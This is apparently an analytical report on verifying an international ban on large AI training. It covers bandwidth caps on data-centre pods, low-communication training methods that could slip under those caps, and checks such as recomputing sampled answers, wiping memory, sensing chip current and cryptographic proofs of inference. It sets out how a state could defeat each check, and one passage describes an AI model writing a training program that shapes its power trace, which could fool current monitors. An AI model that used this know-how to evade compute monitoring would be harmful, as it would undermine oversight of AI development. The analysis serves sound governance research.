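Researchers have barely begun to test whether a bandwidth cap would stop pre-training in the data centres that inspectors can reach. Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran a small trial on four chips, and Lucid Computing calculated how its own design would affect a very large model. In both cases, ordinary pre-training would be impractically slow, but low-communication training would slow down much less. Low-communication training has improved so quickly that a cap loose enough to allow normal text services might slow the training of a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 by a factor of only 7 to 44.

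### The two-server trial

Sarbakysh and Moskvin rented two servers from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, each with two Nvidia A100 chips. Scher, who had helped develop the idea of a cap, supervised the project, so the test was not independent.

They trained two models across both servers: Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, and a smaller Mixtral model that, like DeepSeek-V3, is built from experts. The runs were fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, but the chips exchange data in much the same way as in pre-training. Each server held only part of the model, so at every step it had to fetch the missing parameters from the other server as well as share gradients.

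For comparison, they answered text requests with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and generated images and five-second videos.

| Work | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Training Llama or Mixtral | 2–3 GB/s on average |
| Text, one answer every two seconds | About 10 KB/s on average |
| Large images, one every two seconds | Peaks of about 700 KB/s |
| Short videos | Below 1 MB/s, with long gaps between bursts |

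Training therefore caused at least 100,000 times as much traffic as text. But the servers were answering very few requests, and the difference would be smaller for a busy commercial service.

Training sends data in bursts that last milliseconds, so the monitor's 15-second readings show only averages. Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider the volume alarm, set at 2 GB an hour, more reliable than the speed alarm, set at 1 MB/s, because speed readings are noisy. Ordinary training would reach the hourly limit in about a second.

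### How low-communication training works

The trial also included an attempt to stay under the limit with DiLoCo, a low-communication method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. A round of DiLoCo has four steps:

1. Every copy of the model starts with the same parameters and trains alone for a set number of steps on its own share of the text.
2. Each copy calculates the difference between its old and new parameters.
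3. The copies exchange these differences and average them.
4. They apply the average to the parameters they started with, adding some of the momentum from earlier rounds, and begin again.

If a round lasts 500 steps, the copies exchange data 500 times less often than in ordinary training. They can also compress what they send. The average traffic is then:

traffic = size of the gradient ÷ (steps per round × length of a step × compression factor)

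Later versions fixed some of the method's weaknesses. The original leaves the link idle for most of a round and then uses it for one huge transfer. Streaming DiLoCo divides the parameters into fragments and sends them one at a time while the chips keep computing. In Decoupled DiLoCo, each copy works at its own speed, so a broken chip doesn't hold up the others. SparseLoCo, developed by other researchers, sends only the largest adjustments in each round and carries the rest over to the next.

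### DiLoCo in the trial

Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model again with rounds of 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The link was idle most of the time, but occasional spikes of 150 to 200 MB/s far exceeded the 1 MB/s limit and still triggered the alarm.

However, this run did not try to spread out its traffic, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it a naive attempt. Sending 100 GB at a steady 1 MB/s takes about 28 hours. That would still set off the volume alarm, but sending 2 GB an hour would set off neither alarm and would take 50 hours. The ordinary run, which needed less than an hour and a half at 2 GB/s, would take almost four months at 1 MB/s. The cap therefore delays low-communication training of a small model and may expose it, but does not make it impossible.

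These times are calculated. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report what set off the alarms, but they do not report a training run with the link held to 1 MB/s.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge other limitations of the trial. The chips inside each server exchanged data at about a twentieth of the speed of those in a proper training server. The models fitted on one or two chips, whereas companies spread theirs over dozens and divide the work in several ways at once. The trial left out research experiments, which take up much of AI companies' computing capacity, and other uses of AI chips, such as weather simulation. They chose the alarm levels partly by looking at graphs. They did not test reinforcement learning or methods that adjust only a small fraction of a model's parameters, both of which need less traffic.

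They expect similar results on better hardware, and their first suggestion for further work is to repeat the trial on it. Their second is to make serious attempts to defeat the cap. A government would learn more from the second, because the gap between ordinary training and inference was never much in doubt.

### The largest low-communication runs

Since 2024, several groups have used low-communication methods to train much larger models over the internet. Their runs indicate how the same methods might perform between capped pods.

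*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the test that used the most computation. Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, trained a 72-billion-parameter model. They worked separately for 30 steps, or about 20 minutes, then exchanged updates using SparseLoCo. Each participant sent only the largest 1.6% of its adjustments, using two bits for each value and twelve for its position. This is 146 times less data than sending every adjustment as a 32-bit number, or 73 times less than with the 16-bit numbers assumed in most calculations about caps.

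The exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the chips spent 94.5% of their time computing. Lidin and colleagues give this figure for links that download at 500 megabits a second and upload at 110. But with their settings, each update was about 2 GB, which would take more than two minutes to upload at 110 megabits a second, so the actual links were probably faster.

The finished model scored 67.1% on a widely used test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which trained on nearly twice as much text. It did worse than Llama 2 on several other tests. The two models also trained on different data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of slow links. In *ImportAI 449*, an AI research newsletter, Clark (2026) wrote that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it a bit old-fashioned in 2026.

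Two other projects used pipeline parallelism, in which each participant holds only some of the model's layers. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes training Pluralis-8B on 330 machines, most with consumer graphics chips. The system compressed the traffic between stages about a hundredfold, and the model learned almost as well as one trained in a single cluster. For the same computing power, the system processed 63% as much text as a cluster of H100s. *Orion-100B* (Cruz) reports a demonstration with a 100-billion-parameter model on 48 A100 chips in five American data centres. The run compressed traffic 64-fold and reached about 65% of the speed of an ordinary cluster, but Cruz's team stopped it after two days because of the cost.

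This table estimates the computation for these runs and for INTELLECT-1, an earlier DiLoCo run by the company Prime Intellect:

| Run | Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 |
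| Orion-100B, 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 |

Cruz says Orion-100B is, to the team's knowledge, the largest run of its kind. That is doubtful by number of parameters, because the company 0G says its DiLoCoX software had already worked with 107 billion parameters in 2025. Covenant-72B also used about 700 times as much computation as Orion-100B.

According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth as much computation as the leading models at the time. Their computation was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading models. The thousandfold gap would reassure a government that only wanted to stop new leading models, but the MIRI draft sets a lower limit, and Covenant-72B, which was trained over the internet, reached about half of it.

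### What the savings cost

Training with rare exchanges produces a somewhat worse model for the same computation, because the copies drift apart. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with eight copies on slow links. When the copies exchanged data every 100 steps, the chips were busy only 36% of the time on the slower of two test connections. Exchanging every 1,000 steps raised this to 85% but severely degraded the model, increasing its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 18.7 to 28.2.

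Larger models seem to tolerate the method better. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) compared it with ordinary training at Google for models of up to 9 billion parameters, and found about the same performance with roughly a hundredth of the bandwidth. In one comparison, a 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8% on text tests when trained on eight separate groups of chips and 70.1% with ordinary training. Google DeepMind (2026) also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which is at least twice the highest proposed cap.

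Adding more copies of the model wastes more computation. Epoch AI cites results in which going from one copy to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the computation. It extrapolates that 10,000 copies would need six times as much computation as ordinary training. A state with a few hundred capped pods would lose less than that, and might accept the loss to get a forbidden model.

### What this means for a cap

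DeepSeek-R1 is a useful test case because a 72-chip rack has enough memory to train a whole copy. The next table applies the traffic formula to it, assuming ten-second steps and a central server that combines the updates. The second row uses Covenant-72B's settings. The third row is hypothetical and assumes fewer exchanges and stronger compression than Covenant-72B used.

| Training method | Traffic each way | Slowdown at 125 KB/s | Slowdown at 1 MB/s | Slowdown at 125 MB/s |
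|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange at every step | 134 GB/s | 1.1 million times | 134,000 times | 1,070 times |
| 30 steps per round, 73-fold compression | 61 MB/s | 490 times | 61 times | None |
| 500 steps per round, 100-fold compression | 2.7 MB/s | 21 times | 2.7 times | None |

These figures cover only the time spent waiting for data. The settings would also lower the model's quality, and nobody has used them on a model as large as R1.

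A government could respond by lowering the cap, but only to the point where it starts to interfere with inference. Text services on such a rack need 1.4 to 8.6 MB/s. A cap in that range would slow ordinary training by a factor of at least 15,000, but a run with Covenant-72B's settings by a factor of only 7 to 44. On the same chips, a three-month run with those settings would take between 21 months and 11 years. Having to wait 11 years would probably deter anyone, but 21 months might not deter a state that expected the ban to last for decades.

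### Lucid Computing's calculation

Larger models are more vulnerable to a cap. To train the 60-trillion-parameter model in Lucid's analysis, an operator would have to divide the layers into stages on different pods and send every token's intermediate results through both the cap and the random router. The main formula in the analysis, which an AI research tool generated and nobody has tested, is:

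I ≥ τ₀ · 2(S − 1) · b / (f · β)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| I | Number of times more chip-hours the run needs because of the restrictions | To be calculated |
| τ₀ | Tokens that one pod could train on each second without restrictions | 12,000 |
| S | Number of stages | 16 |
| b | Data passed from one stage to the next for each token | About 32 KB |
| f | Fraction of pods that can use a given message | 1/16 |
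| β | Bandwidth cap for each pod | 125 MB/s |

τ₀ is the pod's speed, 2.88 × 10^17 operations a second, divided by the 2.4 × 10^13 operations needed to train on one token. There are 16 stages because one training copy fills 16 pods, even if the operator also uses the pods' slower memory. Between stages, the model passes 16,384 numbers of two bytes each.

With 16 stages, a token's results cross 15 boundaries on the way forward and 15 on the way back, which takes about 1 MB of data in total. Only one pod in 16 can use a given message, so each token takes up about 16 MB of the pods' incoming capacity. At 125 MB/s, a pod can train on about 8 tokens a second instead of 12,000, or about 1,500 times slower.

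Lucid then assumes that the operator can compress the results fourfold, which lowers the slowdown to a factor of about 370. It uses roughly 350 as its conservative floor. Its example is a training run of about 10^27 FLOP, which would take a single unrestricted pod 110 years. With a 370-fold slowdown, 10,000 pods with a total of 720,000 chips would need about four years.

The floor also assumes that operators cannot choose which pods share a router. If they could, f would rise to 1, and the slowdown would fall to about 94 times, or about 25 times with fourfold compression.

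The assumption about compression is also out of date. Lucid treats even eightfold compression as unproven for pre-training at this scale, but Avraham and colleagues used about 100-fold compression throughout a real pre-training run, and Cruz used 64-fold. With 64-fold compression, the formula gives a lower slowdown of about 24 times, even if the router works as intended. The 10,000 pods would then need about three months.

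That is not a forecast, because Lucid's model has 600 times as many parameters as Orion-100B, and Orion-100B's short run is weak evidence of how good a finished model would be. Rahman cautiously estimates that compression between eight stages would waste 44% of the computation, and Lucid's example has 16 stages. Lucid also leaves out the adjustments that copies of the model would have to exchange, which would be a large share of the remaining traffic. The true slowdown could therefore be well above a factor of 24, but 350 is no longer a safe minimum.

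### Whether better algorithms will close the gap

A cap relies on training sending far more data between chips than inference does, which is true of current methods, but no known principle requires it. The adjustments that copies of a model exchange during training are far larger than the text behind them, but they follow entirely from that text and the current parameters, so in principle they contain no more new information than the text does. The copies could exchange the text instead, but each would then have to repeat all the others' calculations, so they would gain nothing by dividing the work. Nobody knows how close a practical method could come to sending only as much data as the text contains.

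Progress has already overtaken several estimates. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart could only guess that training might work with 10,000 times less traffic. Less than a year and a half later, Covenant-72B cut traffic about 2,200-fold in a real run. Rahman's simulator first assumed 16-fold compression, which Rahman raised to 150-fold after seeing the Covenant-72B results. New variants were still appearing in November 2026, such as *SPICE* (2026), in which copies share a sparse selection of their parameters, and *LACCO* (2026), which overlaps computing with communication.

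A ban could also speed up this research. Epoch AI expects leading companies to have little interest in training over the internet because they can afford more efficient data centres, so smaller groups have done much of the work. If every large company had to work with capped pods, the best-funded engineers in the field would have a reason to make training work over slow links. Governments planning to cheat would have the same reason, and could keep their methods secret, so a verifier couldn't take those methods into account when setting a cap.

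The cap itself would hardly hinder such work. Before Orion-100B, Cruz's team ran about 750 experiments, most of them on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and made its system roughly ten times faster. A model that small fits easily inside one pod. This kind of research also suits AI systems, which can try an idea on a small model, measure how much data it saves and how much worse the model gets, then move on to the next. Existing models would remain available under the ban, and if AI systems can do much of this work, years of progress might take months.

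The gap may not close completely. Each adjustment in training depends on earlier ones, so copies that train separately for too long waste effort or make conflicting adjustments. Methods that succeed on small models can also fail on large ones. Developers could instead train many pod-sized models separately and combine them, but Lucid notes that no published method of this kind matches the quality of a single large model.

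The MIRI draft's limits on research might slow this progress if governments could enforce them. In a scenario based on discussions with the draft's authors, Rahman assumes that training methods would still become 1.5 times as efficient each year, compared with 3 times now. At that rate, a 44-fold slowdown would shrink to about 9-fold in four years if the improvement applied equally to communication. Lucid describes its design as a short- to medium-term deterrent and recommends recalculating the cap as hardware and models change.

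## What a cap does not cover, and the checks that could fill the gap

Even a cap that stopped pods from exchanging any gradients would leave two ways to break a training ban. An operator could train a model inside one pod, where the links are fast, or use the capped pods for reinforcement learning, which consists mostly of inference. To close these gaps, a verifier needs some information about what the chips in a pod are doing, which the cap was meant to make unnecessary.

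### Training inside one pod

A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips with no outside link would reach the MIRI limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 40 days if it ran at Lucid Computing's figure of 2.88 × 10^17 operations a second. That figure is optimistic, since it makes each chip eight times as fast as an H100 running at half its peak 16-bit speed. If the rack is only as fast as 100 H100s running that way, it would take just under eight months.

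The rack would have enough memory for the training run. By a common rule of thumb, the best use of 10^24 FLOP is to train a model of about 90 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens. At 16 bytes per parameter, the model and the running totals kept during training take up about 1.5 TB, and the text takes up 3.6 TB at two bytes per token. Both fit in the rack's 13.5 TB of fast memory. Unless the operator had loaded the text before the inspectors arrived, the operator would have to bring it in under the cap, perhaps disguised as customers' requests. This would take about 42 days at 1 MB/s or 11 months at 125 KB/s.

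Making the pods smaller doesn't solve the problem, because pods small enough to enforce the MIRI limit would be too small to run a large model. At Lucid's speed, a server with eight of these chips would reach the limit in a year, and a single chip would reach it in eight years.

The gap matters much less if the ban's threshold is higher, because one rack would need 110 years to reach 10^27 FLOP. But an operator with 1,000 racks could still complete 1,000 runs of 10^24 FLOP in the same 40 days, each testing a different training method. That would be a large research programme, and its results would reduce the compute needed for any later forbidden run.

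### Reinforcement learning through the cap

To use capped pods for reinforcement learning, a cheat needs a second, hidden cluster that does the actual training:

1. The hidden cluster sends the latest version of the model to the declared pods.
2. The pods make the attempts and send back the text as if they were answering customers.
3. The hidden cluster scores the attempts, adjusts the model and starts again.

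The cap barely affects the second step, because it is meant to let text through, but it does slow the first. A model the size of DeepSeek-R1, stored at one byte per parameter, would take about eight days to enter a pod at 1 MB/s. Developers normally update the model in the pods every few minutes, but reinforcement learning can tolerate older versions of the model, and a developer breaking the ban could send smaller updates. A 3 GB update, for a smaller model or a limited set of parameters, would take 50 minutes at 1 MB/s and about eight hours at 100 KB/s.

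The hidden cluster could be small because most of the computation goes into the attempts. The sceptic who argued that caps alone might hardly slow reinforcement learning assumed a developer with 5% of its chips hidden and 95% under inspection. He or she later added that further checks looked feasible on short notice and that engineers would probably build prototypes of some within months.

The number of hidden chips also determines how strict those checks have to be. If a state has hidden 5% of its computing capacity, and a check limits illicit work on the declared chips to well under 5%, making the check stricter would add little because most of the illicit work would run on the hidden chips. The AI Futures Project's most optimistic estimate is that only 0.1% would stay hidden. To match that, the checks would have to cut the declared chips' usefulness for training about a thousandfold.

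Four kinds of check have reached at least a first test:

| Check | What it can establish | What the verifier learns | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputing recorded answers | Sampled answers came from the declared model | Fingerprints of the traffic and the result of each test | Detailed designs and early prototypes |
| Testing memory | No hidden model or training data was in the pod at that moment | Almost nothing about the model | A first test, too slow for regular use |
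| Sensing electric current | The chip is doing only the kinds of work it did in a reference recording | When the chip is working, and on what kind of task | Tests on single chips |
| Cryptographic proofs | An answer came from a model the operator committed to earlier | The proof, but not the parameters | A research prototype |

### Recomputing a sample of answers

A finished model is a fixed program, so the same request should produce the same answer if someone runs it again with the same settings. A verifier can therefore record what goes in and out of a pod and rerun a sample. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a way for rival states to do this without handing over their data:

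1. Taps on the pod's cables copy the traffic and compute a cryptographic fingerprint of each part.
2. The verifier receives only the signed fingerprints. The operator keeps the records.
3. Later, the verifier picks some fingerprints at random, and the operator has to enter the matching records into an isolated computer system inside the facility.
4. That system checks the records against the fingerprints, reruns the declared model and compares the answers.
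5. The verifier gets a result in a format that both sides agreed on beforehand.

The operator cannot alter a record after the fact, because its fingerprint would no longer match, and cannot know in advance which records the verifier will choose. The verifier needs to check only a small sample. If it reruns one answer in 10,000, an operator who slips in 30,000 false ones has about a 95% chance of being caught. Cankaya relies on this chance of detection because a state that wants to stay in the agreement can't risk being caught even once.

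In practice, answers don't always match exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group their calculations, and a tiny difference can change a word. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) handles this with a compact fingerprint of the model's intermediate results, which stays similar when the results differ only slightly but can still reveal that a provider has changed the model. The method was designed for customers who don't trust a company renting out AI services, a much weaker opponent than a state. The alternative is software that makes every calculation repeatable, which has slowed one company's computing by about 5%.

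A cheat can use whatever tolerance the verifier allows. In current prototypes, about 1% of the output can differ without arousing suspicion, so a pod with a cap of 100 KB/s could leak about 1 KB/s. That is very little for pre-training. Even with the compression and infrequent exchanges used for Covenant-72B, sending one update for a model like DeepSeek-R1 would take about seven months. For reinforcement learning, 1% may be enough, because developers often train on only the best attempts. The sceptic thought the leak would have to fall below 0.01% to prevent such training, and no published prototype has shown that.

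A match also does not rule out training, because the rack could answer customers correctly with half its capacity and train a model with the other half. The operator would have trouble getting the new model out, since 90 billion parameters at one byte each would take almost three years to leak at 1 KB/s. But the operator could leave the model in the rack until it was ready to abandon the agreement.

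Recomputation also cannot show how an answer will be used. An operator could have the declared model write solutions to thousands of programming problems, then secretly train another model on them. Cankaya considers the forbidden use of a permitted model the hardest violation to detect, and wants records detailed enough to be screened for it automatically. This screening would involve examining the content of requests, which a bandwidth cap never requires.

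The isolated system also has to protect the operator's secrets. Strict physical isolation might limit secret transmissions from it to about a kilobit a second, and stealing a trillion-parameter model at that rate would take 250 years. But a clever training method might fit in a few pages of text, so the operator would want an even tighter limit on what the system could send out, and would want to know exactly what each disclosure contained.

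Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to use parts that factories already make. These are targets in a working draft, which Cankaya published partly so that specialists could find its mistakes. The draft leaves open what to do when an answer doesn't match. The cause could be cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. A state that can always blame a malfunction won't be deterred from cheating, but the agreement won't last long if states treat every malfunction as a violation.

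### Checking what is in memory

A training run loses its progress if the memory holding it is erased. A verifier can therefore require the operator to erase a pod's memory from time to time and reload only the declared model.

To prove that the memory is empty, the operator fills it with random-looking data that both sides can generate from an agreed starting number. The verifier then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations and measures how quickly the replies arrive. Generating the data takes so long that an operator who had not stored it could not reply in time. The test has to cover nearly all of the memory, because a 1 GB model would take up less than 0.01% of the memory in a large rack. The verifier learns almost nothing about the declared model, which can be reloaded through a channel that accepts only approved files.

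Erasing a pod's memory is the most direct answer to training inside it. The operator of the 40-day run described above would have to copy about 1.5 TB of progress out before each erasure and back in afterwards. At 1 MB/s, only 86 GB can leave in a day, so a daily erasure would destroy most of the work. At Lucid's cap of 125 MB/s, the operator could save everything in a little over three hours, and the erasure would achieve much less. Memory checks therefore need a low cap as well.

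Reinforcement learning is harder to stop this way. After each erasure, the cheat could reload the declared model at full speed and then send in a 3 GB update, which takes 50 minutes at 1 MB/s. The verifier would have to erase the memory every few minutes to prevent this.

Erasing a rack every day is far from practical. In a first test, Amodo found that one erasure would take about 24 hours, so a rack erased daily would have no time to serve customers. The erasure could also leave more than 100 TB untouched, mostly spare space inside storage drives that the operator could reach by rewriting the drives' built-in software. Moving the drives outside the rack would remove the untouched space and might shorten the process to about 43 minutes, or 3% of each day. Every erasure would also delete the cached conversations that make coding agents affordable to run.

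The verifier could account for the pod's time as well as its memory by estimating how much computation the declared requests needed and comparing it with what the chips could have done. If the two nearly match, the chips had almost no capacity left for other work. But chips generating text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and often use less than half of their capacity for arithmetic. Either the operator would have to fill the rest with pointless calculations that the verifier could check, or the verifier would have to accept that a large share of the capacity was unexplained.

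### Sensing the electric current

Training and inference load a chip differently, which affects the current the chip draws. A sensor clamped around the power cable can measure that current without reading any data or relying on the operator's software.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes a program trained to recognise AI training from recordings of an Nvidia H200 chip running 17 models of 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 other kinds of work. The program was right 97% of the time on model families it had not seen. Its detection rate fell to between 48% and 88% when the operator disguised a training method that adjusts only a few parameters. A second test, which looked for each individual update, raised the rate to at least 98%.

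A program like this can detect only the disguises its designers thought of. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead tried a monitor that needs no examples of AI training. The operator declares everything the chip will do, the verifier records the current while the chip does it, and the monitor then raises an alarm at anything that looks different.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 chip running a small model of 168 million parameters. The chip's declared work was reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle, but it also did hidden training, some of it disguised in five ways, such as alternating it with inference or running both at once. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. In a day-long test, it caught all 188 short episodes of training hidden between periods of inference,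 usually within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The monitor's reliability depends on the reference recording. If the verifier forgets to record one kind of declared work, the monitor usually raises an alarm whenever that work runs, which is a nuisance but easy to notice. If the operator secretly trains during the recording, the monitor learns to accept training and raises no alarm when it happens later. The monitor sets its alarm level from a separate part of the recording, and 18 windows (90 seconds) of training in that part were enough to make it miss the best-disguised run completely.

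The verifier can test a monitor by running known training and checking that the monitor flags it. Kimpson found that this test exposes some bad references but not the one containing 90 seconds of training, because with that reference the monitor still caught ordinary training and missed only disguised training. The verifier would therefore need to watch closely while the reference is recorded and include well-disguised training in its tests. It would also need to record the reference on several days, because monitors using references from a few minutes of one day flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

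A data centre would be a much harder test. At one false alarm per 8.8 hours per chip, a site with 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. The rate for busy chips could be higher or lower, because the chip was idle for nearly all of the 8.8 hours. An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. While the chip ran ordinary scientific-style calculations, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time, so inspectors would have to investigate a lot of innocent work unless operators declared all of it. A company that serves dozens of models and changes them every few weeks would constantly need new recordings.

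The disguises also did not adapt to the monitor. In an informal experiment, an AI model wrote a training program whose power use over time traced the outline of a reclining man. It did this by changing the size and order of the calculations without changing their results. Imitating the fine detail of a current recording is harder than tracing an outline in power use, but a state would have years to practise on its own chips, and the 99.9% figure does not cover an opponent who does that.

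### Cryptographic proofs of inference

Recomputation requires someone to run the operator's model again on equipment that both sides accept. A cryptographic proof avoids this. The operator commits to a model by publishing a fingerprint of its parameters, and can generate a short file for each answer showing that it came from that model. Checking the file takes little computation and reveals nothing more about the parameters.

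Until recently, this was too slow to be practical. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) put the best such methods at thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, March 2026) reported that existing systems needed hundreds of seconds per request even for models with billions of parameters. It proposed checking only samples of the calculation, which is much faster but gives less certainty.

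In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that reduces the overhead to 70 to 95 times ordinary inference, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). A Chinese technology news report, 智东西's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026), describes a test on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter Meta model. One H100 generated the 19 MB proof, and an ordinary processor checked it in about 17 seconds. An earlier system took 17.7 hours to check a proof for the same model, though with a different task and different hardware.

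The operator only has to prove the answers the verifier picks, so even an overhead of 95 times can be workable. If the operator sets aside computing capacity equal to 1% of what it uses for inference, it can prove roughly one answer in 7,000 to 9,500. By the arithmetic above, that is enough to catch anyone who substitutes tens of thousands of answers. As with recomputation, the operator has to commit to all its answers before the verifier chooses which ones to check.

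Anthropic presents the proofs mainly as a way for customers to check that they are getting the model they asked for, and lists verifying limits on AI development as a further use. For a training ban, the proofs have the same limitation as recomputation. They show where an answer came from but not what else the chips were doing, so a rack could produce valid proofs and use its idle time for training. Like the fingerprints for loading models, they also don't show whether the model was permitted.

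Both sides would also need to examine the proof software carefully, because programmers have written proof systems with missing conditions that let an operator prove false statements undetected. Some systems save time by proving a simplified version of the model that uses only whole numbers. In small experiments, the difference between this version and the original left room for about 0.3 hidden bits per token, perhaps a tenth of what the text itself can carry. A verifier would have to count that as a leak, like the rounding differences in recomputation.

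Cryptographic proofs could replace recomputation in Cankaya's design once they are good enough, which may be soon given the progress in 2026. A government worried about training inside a rack would still need memory checks, current sensing or some other way to account for the chips' time.

### Whether to allow only inference

Nearly all of these checks are easier if all training is forbidden in the monitored facility. The verifier then needs only a list of approved models and software, and anything not on it is a violation. If some training is allowed, the verifier has to work out whether a program that changes every day is a permitted experiment or part of a forbidden run, and will probably see much more of the company's research in doing so.

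The AI Futures Project's verification plan therefore starts with inference only and adds verified training later. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) warns against committing all or most of the field's technical and political effort to the first stage, because governments might agree on something other than a complete pause. Checks on training could support an agreement that limits the size of runs and lets smaller ones continue, whereas inference-only checks could not. Lui still thinks inference-only checks are useful and does not suggest that researchers go straight to verifying training, which is probably harder.

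Even the MIRI draft, one of the strictest proposals, allows smaller training runs under monitoring, so someone would have to verify them. Governments could confine approved training to a few much more closely supervised facilities and check that all others run only inference. That would limit the difficult verification to a few sites, but companies would have to move their experiments there and accept that inspectors might learn about them.

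*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), written on behalf of the AI Futures Project, suggests a looser starting point. AI companies would regularly report how they divide their computing capacity among research on more capable AI, safety research and serving customers, and outside auditors would check the reports. Nobody would have to stop training at first. Lifland argues that almost any limit short of switching off the chips depends on such reports, because a company can evade nearly every rule by doing the forbidden work on chips that no one is effectively monitoring.

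Cankaya doubts that totals of this kind are enough against a determined state. The share of computing capacity spent on training, or even the total FLOP of a run, reveals little about which model an operator trained or how it used that model, so Cankaya wants evidence that can identify every piece of work. The disagreement is partly about who is being checked. Auditors who can read a cooperative company's internal records may not need to recompute anything, while a rival government would have a strong incentive to falsify its records.

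The choice may also be less final than it looks, because governments could install some of the equipment for an inference-only pause and later use it to check approved training runs. Cankaya's taps would record all traffic on the cables, and the isolated computers could rerun a training step as well as an answer to a customer if the operator had kept the data. Memory erasure, however, would need exceptions, because a permitted run has to keep its progress, and a current monitor would have to allow some training while still flagging the rest. Kimpson's corrupted references suggest that this would be difficult, because a monitor that had learned to treat a little training as normal missed the rest.

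## What inspectors would do in a data centre

Throttles, taps and current sensors work only if they are fitted to every relevant cable and not bypassed afterwards, so people need to be on site to install them and check for tampering. No one has yet inspected a data centre under an agreement on AI, so the likely procedure has to be inferred from draft rules, engineering proposals and practice in other fields.

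Lucid Computing uses a cluster of 32,000 Nvidia GB200 chips as its reference for a very large training run. A cluster of that size fills about 440 racks, each with 18 slide-out trays of four chips. Inspectors at such a site would have to turn every rack into a separate pod and make sure it stays one.

### Checking the declaration

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the government would already have registered the site's chips. Inspectors enforcing a bandwidth cap would also want a floor plan, a map of the cables and a list of the storage in each pod. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach every site within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. The draft also discourages operators from mixing AI chips with other computers. Mixing them would give inspectors more machines to rule out.

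The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model pre-trained on 6,144 GB300 chips, in 72-chip racks like those in the example. Each tray had four network cards, which gave every chip a connection of 400 gigabits (50 GB) a second to the other racks. Built the same way, the example site would have 32,000 of these connections to declare. If inspectors missed just one, it could carry 400 times as much data as Lucid's cap allows for a whole rack.

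During the reinforcement learning stage, Beam's engineers switched the training chips between five arrangements without losing any progress. A declaration of what each rack is doing can therefore be out of date within days. A map of the wiring stays accurate until someone moves a cable, so it is a better basis for a register that governments update every 90 days.

Next, the inspectors would count the racks and trays and compare serial numbers with the register. Missing chips may have gone to a hidden site. An operator could also try to show the same chips at two sites, so inspectors would have to count at both on the same day or seal each rack after counting it. Labels are easy to copy, but a chip with a secret key installed at manufacture could prove its identity by signing a random number chosen by the inspector, as long as nobody had extracted the key.

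Counting a site's chips does not show what they are doing. Wasil, Reed and colleagues expect in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) that inspections could detect forbidden training only if the chips kept some kind of activity log. Most chips in use today have no log that a rival government would trust. A bandwidth cap partly avoids this problem, because inspectors can check wiring by looking at it.

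### Opening a sample of servers

Lucid Computing wants inspectors to look inside the machines, at least at the start, for undeclared network parts and especially wireless ones. The example site has about 8,000 trays, so inspectors would probably open a random sample. The chance that the sample includes an altered tray is:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − share altered)^(number of checks)

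If the operator has altered 1% of the trays, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 0.1% are altered, the chance falls to 26%, and the inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to get back to 95%.

Even 0.1% could matter, because the chips in a rack already have fast links to one another, so an undeclared card in one tray could connect all 72 chips to other racks. At 400 gigabits a second, the card would send the gradient of a 90-billion-parameter model, about 180 GB, in under four seconds. The next table uses Lucid's estimate of how fast a rack can train and assumes that the operator puts one card in each rack it wants to link.

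| Altered trays | Racks joined | Chance that 300 checks find one | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 (1%) | 80 | 95% | 12 hours | 16 months |
| 8 (0.1%) | 8 | 26% | 5 days | 14 years |

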